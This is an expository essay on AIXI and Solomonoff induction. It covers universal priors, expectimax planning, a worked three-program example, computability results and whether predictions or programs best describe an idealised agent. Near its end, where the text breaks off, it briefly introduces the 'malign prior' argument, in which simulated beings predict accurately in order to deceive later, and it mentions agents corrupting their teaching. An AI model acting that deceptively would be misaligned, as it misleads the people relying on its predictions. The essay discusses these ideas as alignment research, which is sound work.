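# Describing AIXI and other idealised agents by their predictions and plans

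## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI are

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Sequential decision theory works out the best course of action when the probabilities are already known. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents the combination as a mathematical definition of the AI problem, assuming unlimited computing power. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but people study it because it gives a precise account of what ideal learning and acting might be, and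 they can prove theorems about it.

AIXI's beliefs come from a sum over computer programs, but its rule for choosing actions is defined only in terms of probabilities and rewards. One can therefore describe such an agent by what it predicts and plans or by the structure of the programs, and it is not obvious that the two descriptions capture the same facts. This question belongs to agent foundations, the study of idealised models of agents.

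### Programs and their weights

A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine, given a description of any other Turing machine and that machine's input, produces the output that machine would produce. A program here is a string of bits on a universal machine's input tape, and its length is the number of bits. The universal machine chosen for measuring lengths is called the reference machine, and the choice affects the weights.

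Monotone machines are convenient for prediction. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a monotone machine as having separate tapes for input, output and intermediate work. The machine can only read the input tape and only write on the output tape, and it moves along both in one direction. Because the output tape runs one way, the machine cannot change a symbol once it is written, and more input can only make the output longer. The online exposition *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests thinking of the output as the history of a universe, written frame by frame, and the input as the code for that universe's laws. A short program, such as a loop that prints 0101 forever, can produce endless output.

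Suppose we fill the input tape by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the tape begins with a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, which is 1/2 for one bit, 1/8 for three bits and roughly one in a million for twenty. This probability is the program's weight in the theory. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the weighting is a numerical version of Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations.

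The weights only behave like probabilities if no sequence of coin flips is counted twice. If 10 and 101 were both programs, a tape that starts with 101 would count towards both. A prefix-free code avoids this because it is a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another. One way to build such a code is to put the length of each string in front of it. For example, the five-bit description 10110 has length 101 in binary, which has three digits. Its codeword is three ones and a zero, then 101, then the description, which gives 111010110110. A machine reading from the left counts the ones before the first zero to find how many bits encode the length, reads the length, then reads that many more bits and stops, so it needs no end marker. This adds seven bits to a five-bit description, but the added bits are a much smaller share of a long one. Because no codeword begins another,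 at most one can appear at the start of a given tape, so the weights of all the codewords add up to at most one.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts.

### The universal distribution

Solomonoff's proposal was to predict a sequence as if random coin flips on the input tape of a universal monotone machine U had produced it. The universal distribution M gives each finite string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

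M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over the programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p. The sum includes each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. It leaves out longer inputs that start with that program, which again avoids counting the same coin flips twice.

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning on what it has observed. After a string x, the probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa) divided by M(x). Suppose only two programs print an output that starts with the observed string. A three-bit program continues it with a 1, and a five-bit program continues it with a 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the next symbol is a 1 with probability 4/5. In the real sum, infinitely many programs fit any finite string, and the long ones are included with tiny weights. Leike connects this with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation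 that agrees with the evidence.

M is a semimeasure. It assigns at most one to the empty string, and it assigns each string x at least as much as all of x's one-symbol extensions together. For a probability distribution, both would be equalities. The shortfall comes from programs that print x and then never print anything more. M is also lower semicomputable, which means that a computer can approach each value M(x) from below. It does this by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight when that program's output reaches x. The estimate converges to M(x), but nobody can tell at any given moment how far below M(x) it still is.

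There is another way to write the same distribution, and for the puzzle about description it matters a good deal. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) stand for any lower semicomputable semimeasure. One can think of each ν as a probabilistic law for the sequence. A coin with a bias of 2/3 is an example, and so is a rule that prints the digits of pi with certainty. Then

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), where the sum runs over all such ν and w(ν) is a fixed positive weight.

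The programs have dropped out of sight. In their place stands a mixture, a weighted average of probability assignments.

*A Technical Introduction* gives a short proof that the two formulas agree. A random tape that makes a universal machine print anything must begin with a prefix-free description of some monotone machine T. The remaining random bits are T's input. On random input, T prints each string with a definite probability, so it induces a semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises from some monotone machine in this way. The proof then groups the random tapes by the semimeasure induced by the machine they describe. The weight w(ν) is the total probability of all the descriptions that lead to ν, and summing over the groups gives exactly M.

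The literature more often uses a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number of ν in a fixed list of all the semimeasures. Leike credits Wood and colleagues (2011) with showing that the universal distribution can also take this form. The two weightings are similar but not interchangeable. A law with one short description gets a large weight under both, but a law with many longer descriptions can also get a large weight when the weight is the total probability of its descriptions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* warns that this total differs from description length and has worse technical properties in some respects. For example, the weights it gives are probably not lower semicomputable.

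In the mixture form, prediction becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. Each law ν starts with weight w(ν). After the data x, its weight becomes w(ν) · ν(x) / M(x), so weight shifts toward the laws that gave the data a high probability. The forecast is the average of all the laws' forecasts under the new weights.

Since every law has a positive weight, M(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for every ν. This property is called dominance, and Leike uses it to show that M arrives at correct beliefs whenever the data come from a computable probability distribution. If a program p generates the sequence without randomness, the number of wrong guesses over the whole infinite future is at most about 1.4 times the length of p in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes. However, the probability that M gives to the correct next symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable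 function.

### Actions, percepts and value

Solomonoff's predictor only receives data, whereas an agent also acts, and its actions may affect what it observes next. In the usual set-up, which AIXI shares, at each time step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all past actions and percepts. Leike gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network. Its cameras and other sensors supply the observations, and the reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

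A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history (or probabilities for the actions, if the agent randomises). An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. Both rules may use the entire history. Much practical work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains all the relevant information, and often also that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's setting makes neither assumption, so its environments may contain traps that the agent can never escape.

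Hutter depicts the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. This makes AIXI a dualistic agent, meaning that it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike remarks that this model suits a program that plays chess or Go but often fails for agents in the real world, whose environment contains and computes them.

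Carrying the universal distribution over to this setting takes one change. The programs now read the agent's actions as they go:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over the programs p that print the percepts e₁…eₜ when they receive the actions a₁…aₜ.

The letter ξ is xi, and the double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are given. Programs must not let a percept depend on a later action. As before, ξ has an equivalent form as a mixture, this time over environments. The probability of the next percept is again a ratio, ξ of the record with that percept divided by ξ of the record without it.

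Next comes the yardstick for policies. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory discounts. It fixes numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, none of them negative and with a finite total, and multiplies the reward at step k by γₖ. Write Γₜ for the sum of the discounts from step t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = the expectation of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / Γₜ, when π and ν continue the history h.

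Rewards lie between 0 and 1 by convention, and dividing by Γₜ keeps the value in the same range. The most familiar choice is geometric discounting, in which each γ is a constant fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 1/2, the next seven steps carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent is short-sighted. The reward at step k gets the same discount γₖ no matter when the agent calculates the value, so an optimal plan stays optimal as time passes. Hutter's 2003 exposition instead used a finite lifetime and plain sums of rewards, which amounts to a discount that is constant up to the last step and zero afterwards.

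The example below uses the fact that a policy's value under a mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by each environment's probability given the history so far.

### AIXI's rule

AIXI is the agent whose policy has the highest value under ξ. Working out that policy means looking ahead, and the calculation alternates between two operations. For an action a after the history h,

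V(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(h, a, e)) / Γₜ, where the sum runs over all percepts e and r is the reward in e.

The value of the history, V(h), is the largest value of V(h, a) over all actions a. The agent takes any action that attains this maximum.

The two lines unfold into a tree. At the root, the agent takes the maximum value over its possible actions. Each action branches into the possible percepts, and the agent averages over those. These two steps then alternate into the future. Computer scientists call this method expectimax. For an infinite future, one computes the tree to a finite depth and lets the depth grow. Cutting the tree off at step m changes the value by at most Γₘ/Γₜ, so the error goes to zero as m grows.

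The maximum over the second action must sit inside the average over the first percept, because the agent will have seen that percept before choosing the second action and can respond to it. The agent must also look beyond the next reward. In Hutter's chess example, the only reward is for a win at the end of the game, so an agent that considered only the current move's reward would have no reason to prefer one opening to another.

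AIXI has no separate component for learning or exploring. It learns by conditioning ξ on the history. It explores only when, as calculated over the tree, the information gained is expected to increase later reward by more than the reward given up to get it.

### An example with three programs

ξ involves infinitely many programs, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose their codewords are 0, 10 and 110, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. No codeword is the beginning of another. The remaining codeword, 111, belongs to no working program, so 1/8 of the probability is missing, and the calculation counts it as zero reward.

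The agent has two actions, L and R, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. The program 0 computes an environment called Left, in which L always gives 1 and R always gives 0. The program 10 computes Right, in which R always gives 1 and L always gives 0. The program 110 computes Trap, in which both actions give 1 until the agent first takes L. It receives 1 for that action, and every later reward is 0. The discount factor is 1/2, so the normalised weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

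The plan "always L" earns a reward of 1 at every step in Left, which gives it a value of 1 there. It earns nothing in Right. In Trap it earns only the first reward, which is worth 1/2. Its weighted total is 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/8 · 1/2 = 9/16. The same arithmetic gives "always R" a value of 6/16. No fixed sequence of actions does better than 9/16.

A plan that responds to the first reward does better. Suppose the agent tries L, keeps to L if it pays, and otherwise switches to R for good. In Left and Trap, the result is the same as for "always L". In Right, the agent loses only the first reward, so the value there rises from 0 to 1/2. A mirror-image plan tries R first and switches to L if R does not pay.

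| Plan | Value in Left (weight 1/2) | Value in Right (weight 1/4) | Value in Trap (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Always R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6/16 |
| L first, then adapt | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/16 |
| R first, then adapt | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 10/16 |

AIXI's rule gives the same numbers by working through the tree. If the agent takes L, a reward of 1 has probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, because Left and Trap both give that reward. A reward of 0 has probability 1/4. After a reward of 1, Left has probability 4/5 and Trap 1/5, so the best continuation is L, worth 4/5. After a reward of 0, only Right remains possible, and R is worth 1 from then on. The first reward contributes 1/2 · 5/8 = 5/16, and the future contributes 1/2 · (5/8 · 4/5 + 1/4 · 1) = 6/16. The total value of taking L first is therefore 11/16.

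For R, the first reward contributes 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/16. If R gives a reward, the environment is Right or Trap, and R will keep giving rewards in both. If it does not, the environment is Left, and L is worth 1. The future therefore contributes 1/2 · (3/8 + 1/2) = 7/16, and the sum is 10/16. R reveals all that the agent needs to know and never sets off the trap, but L has the higher expected immediate reward. At a discount factor of 1/2, the agent therefore chooses L. A more patient agent, with a discount factor above 2/3, would choose R.

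Now suppose the actual environment is Trap. The agent plays L and receives 1. It plays L again, since Left now has probability 4/5, and receives 0, which rules out Left. The agent's beliefs are now correct, but nothing it can do will ever earn another reward. It followed the best plan according to its initial weights, but playing R throughout would have earned 1 at every step.

### Probabilities for percepts, values for plans

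Standard AIXI assigns no probability to its own choice of L or R in this example. Although its history includes actions, the distribution ξ only gives the probability of a percept if the agent takes a given action. A reward of 1 has probability 5/8 after L and 3/8 after R. These probabilities are for different actions, and they add up to one only because of the weights chosen for the example. L and R themselves have only values, 11/16 and 10/16, which add up to more than one and so could not be the probabilities of two exclusive choices.

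Hutter called such environments "chronological conditional semimeasures". Leike changed "conditional" to "contextual" because the old word misleadingly suggests a joint distribution over actions and percepts, from which one could derive conditional probabilities. An environment is not such a distribution, because the actions are a context that comes from outside it.

A policy and an environment together define a distribution over whole histories. The probability of a history is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the policy gives to the action and the probability that the environment gives to the percept. But the action probabilities come from the policy, which AIXI's rule is meant to determine. AIXI compares plans by considering what would follow from each policy in turn, so it never needs to predict which policy it will adopt.

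### Two senses of "program"

The proposal to describe AIXI by "the structure of programs" could refer to the environment's program or the agent's. Hutter pictures two machines that share tapes, and writes q for the environment's program and p for the agent's.

The environment programs are the ones inside the sum for ξ. They are hypotheses about what the world will send back, such as the strings 0, 10 and 110 in the example. AIXI's rule uses only the length of each program and the percepts it prints in response to actions. If 110 also computed Left, instead of Trap, the mixture would contain Left with a weight of 5/8. Someone who looked only at the distribution could not tell that two programs had contributed to that weight, or how either one works.

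AIXI's definition specifies a policy, which is a function from histories to actions, but not an agent program that would compute it. No such program exists for full AIXI, because its policy is uncomputable. Many exist for the three-program agent. One stores the weights, builds the tree and does the arithmetic at every step. Another only has to play L, stay with L if it earned a reward, and otherwise play R from then on. The two programs take equally good actions and earn the same rewards on every history this agent can reach, but only the first contains anything that looks like beliefs and deliberation.

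Hutter describes an agent's choices in two forms, one that refers to programs and one that doesn't. The functional form lets every agent program p interact with every environment program q and picks the p with the highest average reward, weighting each q by its probability. The iterative form alternates maxima and averages, and contains only probabilities of percepts. A theorem shows that both forms choose the same actions, provided that the probability of a series of percepts equals the total weight of the environment programs that would print it. The theorem covers the universal distribution and every other distribution in which percepts don't depend on later actions.

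## The view that predictions and plans are the right description

If Hutter's two forms always choose the same actions, the programs may be just one way to write down AIXI's probabilities and values. On this view, someone who knows the probability AIXI gives to every percept, after every history and action, and the value it gives to every plan, knows everything about AIXI. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, takes the same attitude to intelligence in general and calls it "unabashedly functional". He defines intelligence by how an agent interacts with its environment, without reference to the agent's inner workings.

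### Deriving the agent from its behaviour

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, set out to derive Solomonoff induction without assuming anything about what goes on inside the predictor. Their agent sees a binary sequence one bit at a time. An unknown program on the reference machine produces the sequence. The agent must pick a program, and it receives a reward R(i, j) if it picks program i when program j is the true source. Sunehag and Hutter require these choices to meet four conditions.

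The computability requirement is that a guess about the future must be a program for the reference machine, which then prints the predicted bits. This replaces the usual assumption that the agent's hypotheses include every computable sequence, and it fixes only what the agent chooses among. If the reward depends only on the printed bits, the program is just a way to represent a prediction. However, Sunehag and Hutter also allow rewards that depend on which program the agent picks. The task is then to find the right explanation, and two programs with the same output are no longer interchangeable.

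Rationality constrains which bets an agent accepts. A bet lists a gain or loss for each program that might be the true source. If the agent accepts a bet, it must reject the same bet with gains and losses swapped, unless it is indifferent. If it accepts two bets, it must accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must be willing to take a bet with no possible loss, and it must not be indifferent to one that gives a gain under every program. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent that obeys these rules acts as if it gave each program j a weight pⱼ. The weights are non-negative and have a finite sum, and the agent accepts every bet for which Σ pⱼ · rⱼ is above zero, where rⱼ is the gain if j is the source.

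The proof is geometric and treats each bet as a point, with one coordinate for the gain or loss in each case. The rule about sums makes the acceptable bets a convex cone, and the rule about swapping makes the rejected bets its mirror image. A flat surface through the origin must then separate the two, and its coefficients are the weights. For example, if an agent is exactly indifferent to a bet that wins 1 if the next bit is a 1 and loses 4 if it is a 0, it is treating a 1 as four times as likely as a 0. Its probability for a 1 is therefore 4/5, whether or not anything inside it stores that number. To choose between two programs, the agent asks whether it would accept the difference between their rewards as a bet, which amounts to picking the program with the higher expected reward. Without the demand of rationality, an agent could pick the same short program every time, whatever the rewards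 were.

This result requires the stakes to shrink towards zero for programs far down the list. If the stakes are only bounded, the theorem gives something weaker than a list of weights. An agent could then give each program zero chance of being the source while being sure that one of them is. Sunehag and Hutter report that an extra assumption rules this out.

The indifference principle sets the weights, which so far could be anything. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes accepts any bet on them whose two payoffs add up to more than zero, which means it gives them equal probability. Sunehag and Hutter apply this to each bit of a codeword in turn, so every further bit halves the weight. In their example, a box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, the carrot gets 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If the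 code has three letters, one for each object, all three get 1/3. The principle therefore determines the weights only once a code has been chosen. Sunehag and Hutter choose the universal machine, and the result is exactly Solomonoff's M. They defend the choice by pointing out that a universal machine can simulate any other machine after reading a fixed prefix, so its weights are never smaller than those from another computable code by more than a constant factor.

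Time consistency constrains how the agent's predictions change as data arrive. Suppose the agent has predicted the next few bits, and the first turns out as predicted. If the rewards are unchanged and concern the same bits, it must stick to the rest of its prediction. If it changed the relative weights of two continuations that both still fit the data, its choice would flip for some set of rewards. The ratios must therefore stay fixed, and the only way to keep them fixed while dropping the refuted continuations is to condition on the data. Without this requirement, an agent could start with Solomonoff's weights and later act as though it had started with others.

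To get AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace computable sequences with computable environments and let the agent choose a policy instead of a program. R(i, j) becomes the total reward of policy i in environment j. The rationality theorem again gives weights, this time for the environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted total reward.

The derivation shows that, once the machine is fixed, anything that meets the four demands makes the same decisions as a Bayesian with Solomonoff's distribution, apart from ties. It still relies on programs, because they are the options and their lengths on one particular machine set the starting odds. The carrot example suggests that this matters a good deal. Sunehag and Hutter describe the outcome as "a completely defined internal procedure", which is a little too strong, because their theorems are about decisions, and a device could make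 all of those decisions without ever calculating a probability. This supports the view that the numbers are what matter.

### Splitting a program

Changing the reference machine shows more directly how little the programs contribute. In the example with three programs, the one-bit codeword 0 computed Left and had a weight of 1/2. A different reference machine could have 00 and 01 as separate programs that both compute Left. The codewords would then be 00, 01, 10 and 110, and still none of them would be the beginning of another. Each new program would have a weight of 1/4.

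If the agent takes L, the probability of a reward is still 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. After that reward, the probability of Left is still (1/2) / (5/8) = 4/5. The plan of trying L first and then adapting is still worth 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/8 · 1/2 = 11/16. Every other prediction and value is also unchanged, because ξ depends on the programs only through a sum, which is the same as before.

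The two new programs can have completely different internal workings. One might be a single instruction to give a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R. The other might simulate a village where a shopkeeper hands a coin to everyone who turns left. If they return the same percepts for every sequence of actions, AIXI makes the same choices whether one of them has all the weight or they share it.

The argument depends on every program contributing to an environment's weight. Much of the literature instead weights an environment by its shortest description alone. Under that rule, the split would cut the weight of Left from 1/2 to 1/4, because its shortest codeword now has two bits. Trying L first would be worth 7/16 and trying R first would be worth 8/16, so the agent would switch from L to R. Someone who holds that the distribution is the right description can accept this, because the split has produced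 a different distribution, which again determines every prediction and value. But the programs can be ignored only after the weights have been fixed.

The mathematics of universal priors gives this view some support. The proof given earlier turns the sum over programs into a mixture over probabilistic laws. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that every mixture that gives all the laws a positive weight is also the sum over the programs of some universal machine, so the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that a single law can be built without fair coin flips on the input tape. The random bits can come from any computable source that gives no individual infinite sequence a positive probability, and for every lower semicomputable semimeasure, some machine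 turns those bits into it. Very different machinery can therefore produce the same probabilities, and nobody could infer the machinery from them.

To refute the splitting argument, a critic would have to find an important fact about AIXI that changes when a program is split in two, even though the distribution stays the same.

### What the guarantees are about

People take Solomonoff induction seriously mainly because of theorems about how well it predicts. These theorems do not depend on the inner structure of programs, as the proof shows. If they did, that would be a strong objection to describing the predictor by its distribution.

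The proof starts from dominance, the fact that M(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for every law ν and string x. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter gives the constant as w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). Suppose first that the true law produces a single sequence with certainty. Dominance then implies that M gives the first n symbols a probability of at least w, however large n is. This probability is at most the product of the probabilities that M gave to each correct symbol in turn, so that product never falls below w.

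If we always guess the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability, then whenever we are wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. The product starts at 1 and never falls below w, so we can make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With w = 2^(−K), that is at most K mistakes over the whole infinite sequence, or 1,000 for a law with a 1,000-bit description. Hutter proves this in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. This bound is tighter than the one of about 1.4 mistakes per bit that follows from his more general theorem.

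When the true law μ is itself random, even a predictor that knows μ will make mistakes, so it makes more sense to compare forecasts. Dominance implies that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for every string x that μ can produce. If we draw x from μ and take the expected value of that logarithm, we get the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far M is from μ. Both probabilities are products over time steps, so the relative entropy splits into a sum with one term for each step. Each term is at least as large as the expected squared gap between the two forecasts at that step. Adding up the steps gives

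Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)),

where a runs over the possible next symbols and E is the expectation under μ. With the usual weights, the right-hand side is about K(μ) · ln 2.

Solomonoff published this bound in 1978. The form here matches, up to an additive constant, the one in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the bound with a constant factor half as large, but the difference doesn't affect the argument here. For a law that takes 20 bits to describe, the total squared error over all time is at most about 14, which over a million predictions averages less than 0.000015 per prediction.

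Because the total is finite, the forecasts of M converge to those of μ with probability one. But the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, so a predictor could go for a very long time without any and then make several. A bound on squared gaps also doesn't immediately give the number of extra wrong guesses that result from using M instead of μ. Hutter bounds that number in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If a predictor that knows μ makes E mistakes, the number of extra mistakes from using M grows no faster than the square root of E, so they become a negligible share of the total as E grows.

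All of these results assume that μ is computable, but the proofs otherwise use only its probabilities and its weight. It makes no difference how the program that computes μ works, or how many programs share the weight. The theorems establish that the forecasts will be right, which is a claim about the distribution, but not that the right program will be found.

A similar result holds for agents that act. Leike and Hutter use a theorem of Hutter's that, for any policy the agent follows, the value of that policy under ξ converges to its true value. The guarantee covers only the policy the agent actually follows. In the example, an agent that has fallen into Trap will correctly expect no reward from then on, but this correct prediction doesn't help it.

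### No program to inspect

A critic can't examine AIXI's own program because AIXI doesn't have one. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine one chooses.

Suppose some program computed AIXI's policy. We could then build an environment that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two match. From the first time they differ, it gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable because the program is, so it has some positive weight w in ξ. If AIXI acts in it, AIXI always does what the program does and always gets 0. By the convergence theorem, the value that AIXI expects from its own policy must approach 0, so at some point it falls below w. But a plan to do something else would get a reward of 1 at every later step in this environment, so its value under ξ is at least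 w. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, which picks the plan with the highest value, so no program can compute AIXI's policy.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. The hierarchy sorts problems by how much help an ordinary computer would need to solve them. Computable problems are at level Δ₁. Problems at Δ₂ are "limit computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody can tell when the current guess is close enough. At Δ₃, the program that makes the guesses may also need an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever halt. The table shows the levels at which Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable policy exists.

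| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI, with the value of a plan as defined above | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, with an older definition of value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Much of the trouble in the middle column comes from ties. In the three-program example, simple arithmetic shows that L and R have exactly the same value when the discount factor is 2/3. Under the full ξ, however, values can only be approximated by estimates that keep improving. If the estimates for two actions keep getting closer together, there is no way to tell whether the actions are tied or one is slightly better. An agent that only has to come within some margin ε of the best value can ignore the difference. It estimates the value of each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. The margin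 can shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the loss goes to zero.

The older definition in the last row counts only the rewards from histories that go on forever, which gives odd results when an environment may end. In one example in *On the Computability of AIXI*, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the older definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the larger one. The newer definition also lowers the near-optimal agent to Δ₂.

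Both papers state in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit computable, but the proof that would support this applies to the older definition, on particular universal machines. For the newer definition, Leike and Hutter show the weaker result that AIXI is uncomputable and no higher than Δ₃. Even near-optimal policies can be impractical, because on one universal machine they construct, any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem.

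The near-optimal agent is more interesting for the question of description, because there are programs that converge to its choices. Many programs do this, and they all count as approximations to AIXI because their choices come within ε of the optimal value, however they are written. Still, Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal that no ordinary machine could approximate would be useless in practice. They therefore require a perfect agent to be limit computable, which means that some program, no matter which, must converge to its choices.

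### Why study an agent that nobody can build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), has defended this kind of theory on methodological grounds. He calls the method unbounded analysis, which means asking how to solve a problem given unlimited computing power. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He was right that someone was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No computer could carry out the search, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, but Shannon already knew what a chess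 program was supposed to work out, which Poe had not.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand the problem. By this standard, AIXI was an important step because it was the first complete specification of a general agent with unlimited computing power, although it covers only an agent that is separate from its environment.

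Yudkowsky's test of whether one could write a program supports describing agents by their predictions and plans, because any program that gives the right answers would pass. Shannon's search tree settles which chess moves are best, and it remains the standard for engines that work in very different ways. AIXI's expectimax tree likewise settles which actions are best for an agent. Yudkowsky also warns that one can make a problem easy by assuming away the confusing part. His example is an agent that decides whether to build a successor by simulating it exactly. The agent would have to be larger than its successor, and it would never need to reason about something it could not fully predict, which was the whole difficulty. An elegant formula for AIXI could mislead in the same way if it leaves out the part one needs.

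Cole Wyeth works at AIXI Labs, an organisation that uses variants of AIXI to study the risks of superintelligent AI. He provisionally takes what he calls the "modest stance", that AIXI is worth studying because no simpler model is rich enough to raise the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. AIXI Labs describes the central problem as how to teach an agent to act competently and with some independence on our behalf, without the agent corrupting the teaching. This problem hardly arises in textbook reinforcement learning, which leaves out traps, whereas AIXI has to generalise about traps without falling into them. The organisation says it would study efficient algorithms with proofs for such environments if they existed, but that demanding good performance in the worst case rules out too much.

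This claim concerns which model to study, and one can accept it without thinking that the distribution describes everything important about an agent. AIXI Labs lists open questions, such as how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and whether another limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

One commenter on the announcement doubted that the model is rich enough. In practice, people use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI maximises the reward it receives. The commenter thought alignment looks more like an assistance game, in which the agent tries to help a person whose goals it must infer from their behaviour. If that is right, one can keep the Bayesian machinery, but AIXI is planning for the wrong problem. I do not think this is an objection to describing agents by their predictions and plans, since an agent in an assistance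 game also has both.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block objected to judging a mind by its behaviour. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is human. The machine only looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists one for every possible conversation up to that point. It behaves intelligently, but it seems wrong to call it intelligent. If that is right, a description of outward behaviour alone leaves out whatever separates the machine from a thinker.

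Legg accepts the case but denies that it matters. In his thesis, he measures intelligence by how well an agent performs across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. An agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, and he does not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. He gives a similar reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Legg argues that his measure already accounts for understanding if it affects performance in any environment. If it doesn't, he says it is not even clear how to define understanding.

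Another version of the worry is that someone can be intelligent without doing anything, such as a person sitting in a dark room and thinking about a problem. Legg answers that when we call people intelligent, we mean that they would show it in some reasonable setting.

Even with only two possible percepts, a lookup table that covers an agent's first 100 decisions needs about 10^30 entries, and one that covers an unlimited future needs infinitely many. Block's argument only requires the table to be possible in principle, so its size doesn't refute him. But any machine of a realistic size that performs well across many environments must be doing something other than looking up answers. Legg's reply works for someone who wants to know what an agent can achieve, but it is less useful for predicting how a particular machine will behave in untested situations, because a finite set of tests never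 reveals the whole policy.

The table also shows how describing an agent by its actions differs from describing it by its predictions. The three-program agent's whole policy, which is to try L and then adapt, fits in a tiny table. The best policy would be the same if the weights for Left, Right and Trap were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A reader therefore cannot tell from the table which predictions produced the policy, or whether any did. Recovering them would also require knowing what the agent would do under other rewards, which is why Sunehag and Hutter require a decision for every possible bet.

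## The view that one must examine the programs inside the distribution

The universal distribution, M, determines every prediction that AIXI makes, but M is uncomputable. Theorems limit its total error over an infinite future, but we can't use them to work out what it predicts tomorrow in a given case. To find that out, one has to ask which programs fit the data so far and which of those are shortest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did this in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (a prior is a distribution before any data have come in). He argued that when people use M for important decisions, the largest share of the weight probably belongs to programs that simulate intelligent beings, who predict accurately for a while so that they can mislead us later. People who accept this argument call the universal distribution "malign", a property they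 would have had no reason to suspect without examining the programs.

### A program with a world inside it

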